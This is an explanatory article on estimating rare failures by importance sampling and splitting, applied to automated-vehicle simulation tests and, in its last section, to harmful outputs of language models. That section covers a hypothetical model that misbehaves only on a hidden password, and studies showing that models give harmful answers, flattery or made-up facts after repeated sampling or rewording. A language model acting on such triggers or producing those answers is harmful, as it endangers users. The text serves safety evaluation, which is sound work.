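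Failures in that experiment were common enough for plain sampling to find thousands of them. For much rarer failures, the last term of the formula dominates. With 10,000 draws, a tenth of them from the ordinary distribution, the 95% upper limit can't be lower than about 0.9%, even if the estimate is 2.9 in 10 million. Plain sampling would give a lower limit, 0.03% by the rule of three, after 10,000 runs without a failure. The formula has to allow for failures like those below −5, because a single one with a weight of 10 would raise the estimate by 0.1 percentage points.

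Stronger guarantees need assumptions about where the failures are. Wang and colleagues derive an explicit error bound for a method that finds the most likely failure point, then shapes the proposal to fit the boundary between success and failure near that point. The bound does not grow as the event becomes rarer, and it grows only moderately with the number of variables. But it applies only to events whose probability is concentrated near one most likely point, so it does not cover the two-sided example.

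### The cross-entropy method

So far the tester has chosen the proposal by hand. The cross-entropy method finds one by solving a series of easier problems. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, describes the method as an adaptive form of importance sampling.

In the one-sided example, the method might begin with 1,000 draws from the standard normal distribution. Probably none will be near 5, so the method temporarily lowers the threshold to about 1.28, which a tenth of the draws exceed. It then moves the centre of the bell curve to the weighted average of those draws, about 1.76, and takes the next 1,000 draws from the new curve. A tenth of these exceed 3.04, and the centre moves to 3.32. After a third round it moves to 4.80. In the fourth round, many draws exceed 5, so the method uses the real threshold and settles on a centre of about 5.19. A fresh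 sample from this final curve, with the usual weights, gives the estimate.

The method is named after its refitting rule. At each round, it chooses the distribution closest to the ideal proposal from a family such as bell curves, measuring closeness by the same quantity D used in the sample-size rule.

A close fit by this measure can still be a bad proposal. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) fitted a normal distribution to the event that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, adjusting both its centre and its width. Most values above 4 are only slightly above it, so the best fit was very narrow, with a variance of 0.047. The weights of occasional draws further out then grow without limit, and the estimate has infinite variance. To keep the estimate's variance finite, a normal proposal needs more than half the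 variance of the original normal distribution.

Lorek and colleagues extended that requirement to mixtures of bell curves and enforced it during fitting. Across seven test problems with 20 runs each, an unconstrained version of their first fitting stage gave a zero or unusable estimate in 99 of the 140 runs, while the constrained version never did. They concede that it can still miss separate regions of the event.

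The adaptive steps can themselves cause the sampler to miss a failure region. Owen used the cross-entropy method to estimate the probability that the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable can exceed 6, so there are two failure regions. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal moved towards large values of one variable and stopped sampling large values of the other, and the estimate was about half the true probability. The method worked when both variables had to exceed 6, which left only one failure region.

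### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the ordinary distribution alone and copies the runs that come closest to failure. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) cites work on it by Kahn and Harris from 1951. The method needs a score that rises as a run approaches the event, and a ladder of levels on that score. To reach the top level, a run has to pass all the others, so the probability of the event is a product:

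p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(reach the event, given the last level)

A tester can divide the path to a 1-in-a-million event into six levels, each reached by about one in ten of the runs that reached the level before. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, and makes ten copies of each to get back to 1,000. In a simulation that unfolds over time, each copy continues from the moment its parent reached the level, with fresh random numbers so that the copies diverge. About 100 of them reach the second level, and the tester copies those in the same way. After six levels, the tester multiplies the six observed fractions to get an estimate of about 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

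If the results at each level were independent, splitting with 10,000 runs per level, or 60,000 altogether, would give a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million runs for the same error. The real error of splitting is larger because copies of the same parent resemble each other.

Splitting also works when nothing unfolds over time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of it for language models. The algorithm discards the cases below the current level, copies the survivors, and then changes the copies slightly at random while keeping them above the level. In the one-sided normal example, if one in ten of the remaining cases passes each level, the levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. One case in a million passes all six levels, and about 29% of those cases are also above 5, so multiplying the two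 gives the right answer.

#### What the score has to measure

A pass/fail result doesn't work as a score because it is the same for every run that hasn't failed. The score has to distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run; for a car, it might be the smallest gap to another vehicle. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) adds the condition that every case in the rare event must score at least as high as the top level. The two-sided example breaks this condition when X is the score. Cases near −5 have the lowest scores, so the algorithm discards them at the first level and estimates only half of the true probability. The distance of X from zero would work as a score, but only a tester who suspected failures on both sides would choose it.

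A score can satisfy the condition and still rank runs badly before they reach the event. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) gives the example of a system with mains electricity and a backup supply, which fails only if the backup goes down before the mains does. The shortest route to failure is for the backup to fail twice, close to the earliest time the model allows, while the mains lasts until almost the latest time. A score based only on which parts are currently working can't distinguish a run with this timing from a harmless one.

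*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) described a program that builds a score for such systems automatically. The program searches backwards from the failed states to find the smallest number of steps to failure from each state and the timings that would allow failure. The 2026 version considers all the times at which a part could still fail, instead of one time drawn in advance, and stops runs that can no longer fail before the deadline. In tests on fault models and a queueing network, these changes made the estimates substantially more accurate. The backward search needs a formal model of every state and transition, which engineers may have for a power supply but not for a neural network.

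#### Choosing the levels

Dengler and colleagues explain that with too few levels, most runs end before reaching the next one, while too many levels waste effort on copying. Some testers make a short pilot run first and set the levels so that no single step is rare, as in *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025). *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm for accurate estimation* (2026) describes adaptive splitting, which sets the levels during the run. It uses the current scores to place the next level where a chosen share of the cases will pass, which keeps the steps about equally hard.

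*A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites an analysis that recommends choosing the number of copies per surviving run so that the population stays stable from level to level. If one run in ten passes each level, that means ten copies per survivor. Five copies would halve the population at each level, leaving a sixty-fourth of it after six levels, while twenty would double it each time, multiplying it by 64 over the same six levels.

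Choosing the levels automatically makes each step easier, but it doesn't correct a poor score. If the score is X, the algorithm will find an efficient sequence of levels up to 5 and discard everything near −5.

### What the sampling cannot correct

Importance sampling and splitting both estimate how often the system would fail if the assumed ordinary distribution were correct. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) argues that, for financial losses, importance sampling can be valid for the assumed model and still give a biased estimate of the real risk if the model has the wrong tail.

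Such errors can make rare-event estimates very inaccurate. If the standard deviation of X is really 1.1 instead of 1, the chance of exceeding 5 is about 2.7 in a million, almost ten times the original figure. If X has the assumed mean and standard deviation but a heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the chance is about 7 in 10,000, more than 2,000 times the original. In both cases, a tester who assumed the standard normal distribution would still report 2.9 in 10 million, give or take 2.4%.

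The certification company DNV says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantees from Dietrich and colleagues' method hold only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the assumed operating distribution is appropriate.

Testers can check how much their estimate depends on the ordinary distribution they assumed, f. Because f enters the calculation only through the weights, they can recalculate the weights for a different f and get a new estimate from the same runs. Owen calls these "what-if simulations" and warns that the effective sample size falls quickly as the new f moves away from the distribution the runs were sampled from. Testers still need evidence from real use to choose between the distributions.

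These methods can't account for events that the simulator or the assumed distribution leaves out. Splitting can copy a run any number of times, but no copy can enter a state that the simulator doesn't contain. Importance sampling also fails, even if engineers add the missing event to the simulator and to the proposal distribution g. Each sample is weighted by f(x)/g(x), and f(x) is zero for an event that the assumed distribution f leaves out, so the system could fail every time the event occurred without changing the estimate.

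## Simulation studies of automated vehicles

For an automated vehicle, the ordinary distribution of situations depends mostly on how other people drive. Researchers have to model that behavior from traffic recordings, which rarely include crashes. They then need to produce enough simulated crashes to count, and to show that these happen as often as real crashes and in the same ways. They have made much more progress on producing simulated crashes than on matching them to real ones.

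### Where test scenarios come from

Many tests cover a short scenario, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road, instead of a whole trip. A scenario has a few adjustable numbers, and each combination of values is one test case.

Some scenarios come from lists that experts draw up. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a test of basic skills modelled on the human driving test. For the trial in *Part II* (2026), they picked 14 skills from an existing library. The list covers crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding Michigan county in 2021, but leaves out the types that made up the rest. The same type of crash can also happen in more ways than one scenario covers.

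Traffic data can then supply values for a scenario's parameters. The cut-in scenario has two parameters, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, and the researchers took their distribution from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They graded each combination by how hard the test car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers braked. They dropped the trivial cases and those that demanded more braking than any recorded driver had managed, then ran each of the remaining 36 cases three times. The tests therefore deliberately exclude the hardest cut-ins, although people do crash in them.

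Passing those 36 cases counts as passing the skill, on the assumption that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones. In the worked example, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case at zero. They later found a counterexample in their own traffic simulation, where Autoware, an open-source driving system, got stuck in a small roundabout only when an entering car was in one particular position relative to it. A grid of test cases could easily miss such a failure.

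Crash reports supply situations that ordinary recordings lack. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) presents a program that turns American crash reports into simulations. It downloads a map of the site, uses a language model to estimate where each vehicle started, and drives both vehicles towards the reported point of impact. Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 52 became working scenarios. The program rejected 17 because its map converter flattens overpasses and tunnels, and another 18 because the report was incomplete or gave an inconsistent location. In the other 13, the simulated vehicles failed to collide. These losses aren't random, and the finished set contains no crashes on overpasses. It also contains no pedestrians or cyclists, because the researchers kept only crashes between two vehicles. Since the reports mostly concern human drivers, they provide little information about mistakes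 that only software would make.

These sources cannot supply a hazard that nobody has recorded or imagined. The international standard ISO 21448 addresses this gap. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. No standard can list the unknown scenarios, so this evidence has to come from methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation.

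### Learning the traffic from data

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), by O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, was an early attempt at such a simulation. It simulated two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with one car under test and five others around it. The researchers modelled the other drivers by generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one neural network drives while a second is trained to distinguish its driving from recordings of real motorists. The first network improves until the second can no longer reliably tell them apart. They trained several driving networks and used the differences between them to define a range of driving styles. For each run, they drew a style from this range, along with starting positions, angles and speeds.

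They then used the cross-entropy method to shift these distributions round by round towards dangerous traffic. In the altered traffic, other cars tended to box in the test car, and the ones behind it started out 20% faster. The researchers tested two driving systems, one relying mainly on lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and one that also used camera images. They report that the altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

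A "dangerous event" here meant that the time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes course, fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds, whether or not a crash followed. The simulator measured this from the centre of the test car, which gave sideswipes the lowest values, so the search found many sideswipes.

The reduction in simulation runs was also smaller than the headline result suggests. For the lidar system at the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs drawn from the altered distribution gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous events per million runs, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave an estimate of 20, with a standard error of 14.1. Matching the smaller error would take about 2.5 times as many plain runs. But finding the altered distribution had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000, and 600,000 plain runs would have given a smaller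 error.

For the camera system, the search took only 20,000 runs, and the variance at the strictest threshold fell about sixfold. However, at all four thresholds the researchers tried, the importance-sampling estimate was 33% to 56% lower than the one from plain sampling. The largest gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but importance sampling would also give low estimates if it missed some kinds of failure.

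O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate, but they add that the method can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is wrong. An engineer looking for faults to fix can therefore use a simulator that is too inaccurate to estimate a crash rate.

### The curse of rarity

The search on Interstate 80 had to adjust about 500 numbers. A search in a city would have to adjust far more, because many road users each make a new decision every fraction of a second. A neural network is the obvious tool for this, but Liu and Feng explain why it is hard to train an ordinary one for the task, a problem they call the "curse of rarity".

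A network learns through many small adjustments, each of which averages the suggestions from a batch of examples. If one example in a million contains any danger, almost every batch consists entirely of safe driving, and its average suggestion is noise. Liu and Feng compare this average with one that ignores the safe examples:

Variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using only dangerous examples

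Here r, the rarity of the dangerous examples, is the negative base-10 logarithm of their probability. If they make up one example in a million, r is 6, and ignoring the safe examples cuts the variance at least a million-fold. The result assumes that the updates from safe examples cancel out on average, and that the update from a dangerous example is typically no larger than the update from a safe one. Liu and Feng argue that both assumptions hold approximately, especially early in training.

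Standard techniques for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 common examples to each rare one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), from Liu and Feng's group at the University of Michigan, applied this idea. The aim was to train the surrounding cars to endanger the car under test while keeping track of how unlikely their behaviour was.

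At each time step, the program calculates a "criticality" score, a deliberately high estimate of the chance that the test car will crash within a short time, such as a second. It deletes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins up the rest. Critical steps that were several seconds apart become adjacent, so the network can learn from a crash about the cut-in that led to it. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps and 80.5% of whole runs. A network trained on the full data never learned to cause crashes, but one trained on the remaining 0.7% of steps did.

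In the main experiments, the network set the probability that the most threatening surrounding car at each moment would make a hazardous manoeuvre, while all the other cars followed the traffic model. Each crash brought the network a penalty that grew with the crash's importance weight, so it learned to favour crashes that ordinary traffic would be relatively likely to produce. The researchers didn't simply reward crashes, because a set of very unlikely crashes would give a poor estimate.

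The weight of a run is a product over all its time steps:

Weight = Π P(manoeuvre | situation) / q(manoeuvre | situation)

The manoeuvre has probability p in ordinary simulated traffic and q in the altered traffic. At uncritical moments p and q are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the weights don't become extreme just because a drive is long. The estimate is right on average provided q is above zero for every manoeuvre in a run that could end in a crash.

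The simplest test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. About 3.2 in 1,000 runs in the altered traffic ended in a crash. After weighting, this rate agreed with the 1.58 in 10 million that the researchers found by plain sampling. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs with plain sampling and about 91,000 with the new method, or 2,100 times fewer. On 25-kilometre trips, the new method needed about 940 times fewer runs.

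This study checked the accelerated estimate against 234 million plain runs, a sample size few other studies can match. At that crash rate, those runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily miss an error of 20%, and it is even weaker for any single type of crash.

Such an error arose when the researchers first trained the network on traffic that it was itself controlling. The simulated crash rate rose during training, which suggested that training was working, but the final estimate was too low. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

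The largest speed-ups come from tests with a real car. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* describes tests in which a physical car drives around a track and reacts to virtual traffic. The car, a Lincoln running Autoware, needed 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one to estimate its crash rate to within 30%. Feng and colleagues estimate that plain sampling would need 25 million and 21 million runs, which makes their method more than 100,000 times faster. Because 25 million runs are too many to drive, that figure must be calculated from the estimated crash rate. If the 156 runs missed a type of crash, the estimated rate would be too low and the speed-up would be overstated.

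Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their method gives the same answer on average as plain sampling in their simulated traffic. They also state that results in this traffic can represent real-world safety, because they built it entirely from recorded driving. Their experiments don't test this much stronger claim. The traffic model varies the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios. It leaves out weather, roadworks and faulty digital information, among other things, so crashes that depend on them are excluded events.

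### Adding human error

By 2026 the Michigan group had concluded that recorded driving was not enough to make a simulation accurate. In Part I of their safety assessment, Liu and colleagues write that a simulation can reproduce everyday behaviour realistically and still have the wrong crash rate, because the recordings contain so few dangerous events. The group now adds crash-causing mistakes to its simulations.

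The simulation is based on research into crash causes, which attributes about 41% of errors to recognition (such as not noticing another car), 33% to decisions, 11% to the execution of a manoeuvre and 7% to sleep. Each simulated driver has some probability of ignoring one of the six nearest road users for a while. This mechanism leads to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts, but it would not by itself produce a burst tyre or a load falling off a lorry.

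The researchers then calibrate the probabilities of the errors against recorded crashes. They predict the frequency of each crash type k as:

Predicted frequency of type k = Σ Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ, summed over the errors i

Aₖᵢ is the number of type-k crashes that error i currently contributes, and Iᵢ is a factor between 0.5 and 2 that multiplies that error's probability. An optimiser picks the factors that bring the predictions closest to the real frequencies.

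The formula assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. That fails when a crash requires two mistakes at once. If both drivers have to be inattentive, for example, doubling inattention quadruples the crashes. Liu and colleagues concede that the assumption "holds only locally", so they limit each change, run the simulation again and recalculate. This removes much of the problem, because each round compares the real frequencies with a new simulation. A more lasting problem is that different mixtures of errors could produce the same crash totals, and an automated car might cope well with one mixture but badly with another.

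Liu and colleagues report in Part II that human drivers in the calibrated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. Since the calibration adjusts the traffic to match real crashes, this agreement mainly confirms that the calibration worked. Predicting the crashes of a city whose records the researchers had not used would be a stronger test.

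#### The results for Autoware

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. In the traffic simulation, which took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours, it had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

The simulation also revealed faults that the skill tests had not been designed to find, including the roundabout fault, which Autoware's developers have since fixed. Another fault made Autoware stop in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic signals. The real car had similar crashes with virtual traffic in a track trial, which the group had already described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

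However, Autoware was an easy test of rare-event estimation. It crashed 3 times per 1,000 miles, so plain sampling would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. The method is meant for cars that crash about as rarely as human drivers do, and an error in the estimate would be much harder to notice for those cars.

The acceleration also depends on a guess about which moments are dangerous. The program has no access to the internal workings of the car under test, so it uses a model of human driving to calculate the chance of a crash. It therefore doesn't increase the frequency of situations that are easy for people but hard for the car's software. Failures in those situations occur only at their ordinary rate, so a test short enough to be practical will miss most of them.

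The crash rate also excludes crashes caused by errors in Autoware's perception, because the researchers gave the software the true position of every object instead of making it interpret camera and lidar data. They tested it only in the daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, at up to 30 mph. Both choices probably make the car look safer than it would be on the road.

The group also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on the track, and it passed all ten cases across two skills. Even if the researchers had chosen those cases at random, ten passes would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%.

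### What the other driver does before impact

Errors in the simulated traffic can also make a car look more dangerous than it is. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared simulated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. They divided a crash into four stages, in which a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, makes an emergency response, and collides. In the real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard as the impact approached. In two existing crash generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating towards the test car and did little or nothing to avoid it.

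If the other driver in a simulation never brakes, the automated car has to avoid the collision alone, and any collision happens at a higher speed. The simulation will therefore tend to overstate both the probability of failure and its severity. It can also hide a danger, because a real driver may swerve at the last moment into the automated car's escape path.

Peng and colleagues' program, CrashSim, starts with a scene from ordinary traffic. A model that can interpret images picks out a vehicle that might cause a crash, and the program looks up a similar crash in a small library of real ones. It then steers the simulated vehicles to follow the timing and relative motion of the real crash. The emergency response, when drivers try to avoid the crash, took up 22% of the process in CrashSim's crashes, up from 12% without the library but still below the 32% in real crashes.

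Crash reports often omit last-second evasive manoeuvres. Partly for this reason, Salsabil and Elbaum allow some error in their reconstructions. They accept a reconstruction if the impact is within five metres of the reported place and each point of contact is within two hours of the reported one on a clock face.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. They tested five driving programs on it and on the everyday scenes it was made from. On a normalised scale, the best and worst programs differed by 0.08 in everyday traffic and 0.58 on nuCrash, so testing on the everyday scenes alone would have missed large differences in how the programs handle emergencies. The result is useful for choosing between programs, but nuCrash, like other collections of hard cases, can't be used to estimate a crash rate. Its mix of crash types resembles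 that of real crashes, though it has too many lane-change crashes because the original scenes had many cars in adjacent lanes.

### From the simulator to the road

Many studies examine how well simulation matches reality, but few trace how a simulation error affects the test result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the mismatch. They distinguish false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. Perception-free tests like Autoware's risk false confidence, while simulated traffic that never brakes risks false alarms. A simulator can produce both errors, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

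Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Just three combined measurements of sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This matters because a better-looking image may not change how a car drives, while a small error in timing can turn a near miss into a crash. Running a second simulator may not reveal an error, since both simulators can share it.

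Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that the accuracy a simulator needs depends on the decision the test supports. To find a fault, a simulator only has to produce a situation that engineers can then check, as they did with the roundabout. Comparing two versions of the same software requires more accuracy, though some simulator errors will affect both versions equally. Estimating the crash rate on real roads requires the most, because every error in the simulated traffic, sensors or mix of situations directly affects the estimate.

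Accelerated testing reduces only sampling error, so the resulting crash rate still applies only to the simulated world. The simulation used to test Autoware had perfect perception, fair weather and drivers whose mistakes Michigan researchers tuned to local crash records. Its rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles is good evidence that Autoware was not ready for the road, since that rate would have to be a thousand times too high to reverse the conclusion. If the same simulator gave a car a crash rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, a modest error in the traffic model could reverse the comparison.

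Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same tests in simulation and on a track, then publishing how often the results disagree in each direction. This comparison can fail to reveal that a simulator misses rare crashes. If 1,000 pairs of one-mile runs produced no disagreement, the simulator could still miss a crash in up to 3 of every 1,000 runs, by the rule of three. Human drivers crash about 3 times per million miles, so the simulator could miss crashes at up to 1,000 times the human crash rate.

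Researchers can learn more from each pair of simulated and track runs by replaying simulated crashes on the track, as the Michigan equipment would allow. The replays would show how many of those crashes are false alarms. They would reveal much less about false confidence, where the simulation misses a crash that would really happen, because those simulated runs look like any other uneventful drive and researchers wouldn't know to replay them.

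## Experiments that measure rare harmful outputs in language models

In driving tests, the rare events are mostly unusual situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another driver swerving. A language model can also fail on rare occasions in an ordinary situation, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A few unlikely draws can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

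The probability of a harmful output therefore depends on both the query and the answer:

P(harmful output) = Σ P(query) × P(harmful answer | query), summed over all queries

The second factor is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Suppose two models each give one harmful answer per million queries. The first always fails on one query in a million and never on the others, while the second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query. Red-teamers might find a query that makes the first model fail, but no query is more likely than any other to make the second fail. After release, anyone who learns the first model's bad query can get a harmful answer every time, while a user of the second would need about a million attempts.

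### Estimating risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, argued in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) that testers need a way to estimate tail risk without first finding an input that causes a failure, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. For example, a model could behave badly only when a prompt contains a particular 20-character password. Testers who don't know the password will almost certainly never find it. But if they could work out from the model's internal calculations that it checks for a 20-character string, they could estimate how often a random prompt would match. Even if random matches are very rare, someone who knows the password can enter it as often as they like.

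In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often a language model would choose a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens from eight specified distributions. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness was in the input. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution.

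Some of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the target token and reweighting them. Others used the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates from an input, and could work without any input that produced the token. One of these split each recorded set of activations into the part that most affects the target token and the remainder, then combined every first part with every remainder. With 10,000 recorded inputs, this gives 100 million combinations to check. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true of real activations.

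In Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments, importance sampling methods, which have to find failing inputs, gave more accurate estimates than methods that don't. However, before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them all using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Testers couldn't make that adjustment in practice, because the true probability is what they are trying to estimate.

### Estimates of zero

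*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same benchmark without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero for a possible event, which is one reason they needed the adjustment. The new study's rule keeps the penalty finite and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

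The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the study penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. The study's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations, with a score based on how far the target token is behind the nearest competing token. When the two penalties were roughly equal, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did best because its errors were mostly overestimates.

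Under the 2024 rule, the penalty for estimating p̂ when the true probability is p is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. At a factor of 100, the penalties are 94 and 3.6. A company deciding whether to release a model might want a rule that penalizes underestimates more, since an underestimate could lead it to release something dangerous. A team deciding which of 500 possible failures to investigate first has more reason to weigh overestimates and underestimates equally, because false alarms would use up its time.

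The study found a tendency to overestimate in models with at most four layers, and this tendency is useful only if it is dependable. Both activation methods can also count combinations of activations that no real text would produce. The reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

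Work on simpler networks gives some support to the Alignment Research Center's original hope. In *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling*, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) approximated the distribution of a network's activations layer by layer, without running samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that those networks had random weights and simple random inputs. Trained language models have much more complicated structure.

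### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the other source of rarity by keeping each query fixed and measuring how often the model's answer was harmful. They gave five open models with safety training 313 openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 random answers to each.

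| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the percentage of queries that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the percentage of answers that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore reach 74.0% and still refuse almost every time. This means a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model will always refuse.

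The number of answers sampled per query also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query, Qwen2.5-7B had done so for fewer. A company should compare the models' average elicitation probabilities if each user asks once, but the number of queries that eventually succeed matters more if an attacker can resubmit a request automatically.

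#### Reweighted answers

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling. They sampled from a proposal model that blended the tested model with an altered version that gave harmful answers more readily. They then weighted each harmful answer by the product, over its tokens, of the tested model's probability divided by the proposal model's.

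The blending resembles the defensive mixture used in other importance sampling, but it is applied at every token. If the original model makes up a tenth of the blend, each token can contribute a factor of at most 10. Over 20 tokens, the product could in principle still reach 10^20, so the blend gives much weaker protection than mixing whole answers would.

The reweighted estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering the user and making up facts, two faults that arise in answers to innocent questions. These tests were small, with two models and 20 questions for each fault.

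The comparison can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because the reference values came from plain sampling with 10,000 answers per query. Angell and colleagues also left out queries with no harmful answers in the reference sample. For Olmo-3-7B, this removed 82% of the queries, including those likely to have the lowest true risk. For one query to Phi-4, their method estimated the risk at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check.

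#### Different wordings

The researchers next asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. Rewording a query often changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling can easily confirm a rate like 28%, but not one of 1 in 8 million.

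An output that is rare for one wording can thus be common for another, so testing only one wording could be very misleading. If users chose the original wording and each of its 25 rewordings equally often, and only the worst one ever led to a harmful answer, the average risk would be about 1%, roughly 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

Angell and colleagues therefore used many queries to forecast the risk from new ones, building on forecasting work by Jones and others. If a share s of the evaluated queries have an elicitation probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is:

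1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 1% of queries are above the threshold, a set of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that is. The forecasts closely matched the results on held-out queries.

However, the new queries were similar to the evaluation queries. The researchers pooled the 7,725 rewordings and randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to the simulated deployment. With 25 rewordings of each question, almost every question would have appeared in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar questions, but it provides little evidence about questions on other subjects or about a deployment where the mix of queries changes.

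### Events with known probabilities

To check estimates of much rarer events, researchers need events whose true probability they can calculate another way. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) mostly used the appearance of a particular token in a short text. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many runs, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability.

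If the token has a probability of 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 steps, the run contributes 1 in a billion to the estimate, even though the token almost certainly never appears. The relative error of these reference values was about 1% for the rarest events.

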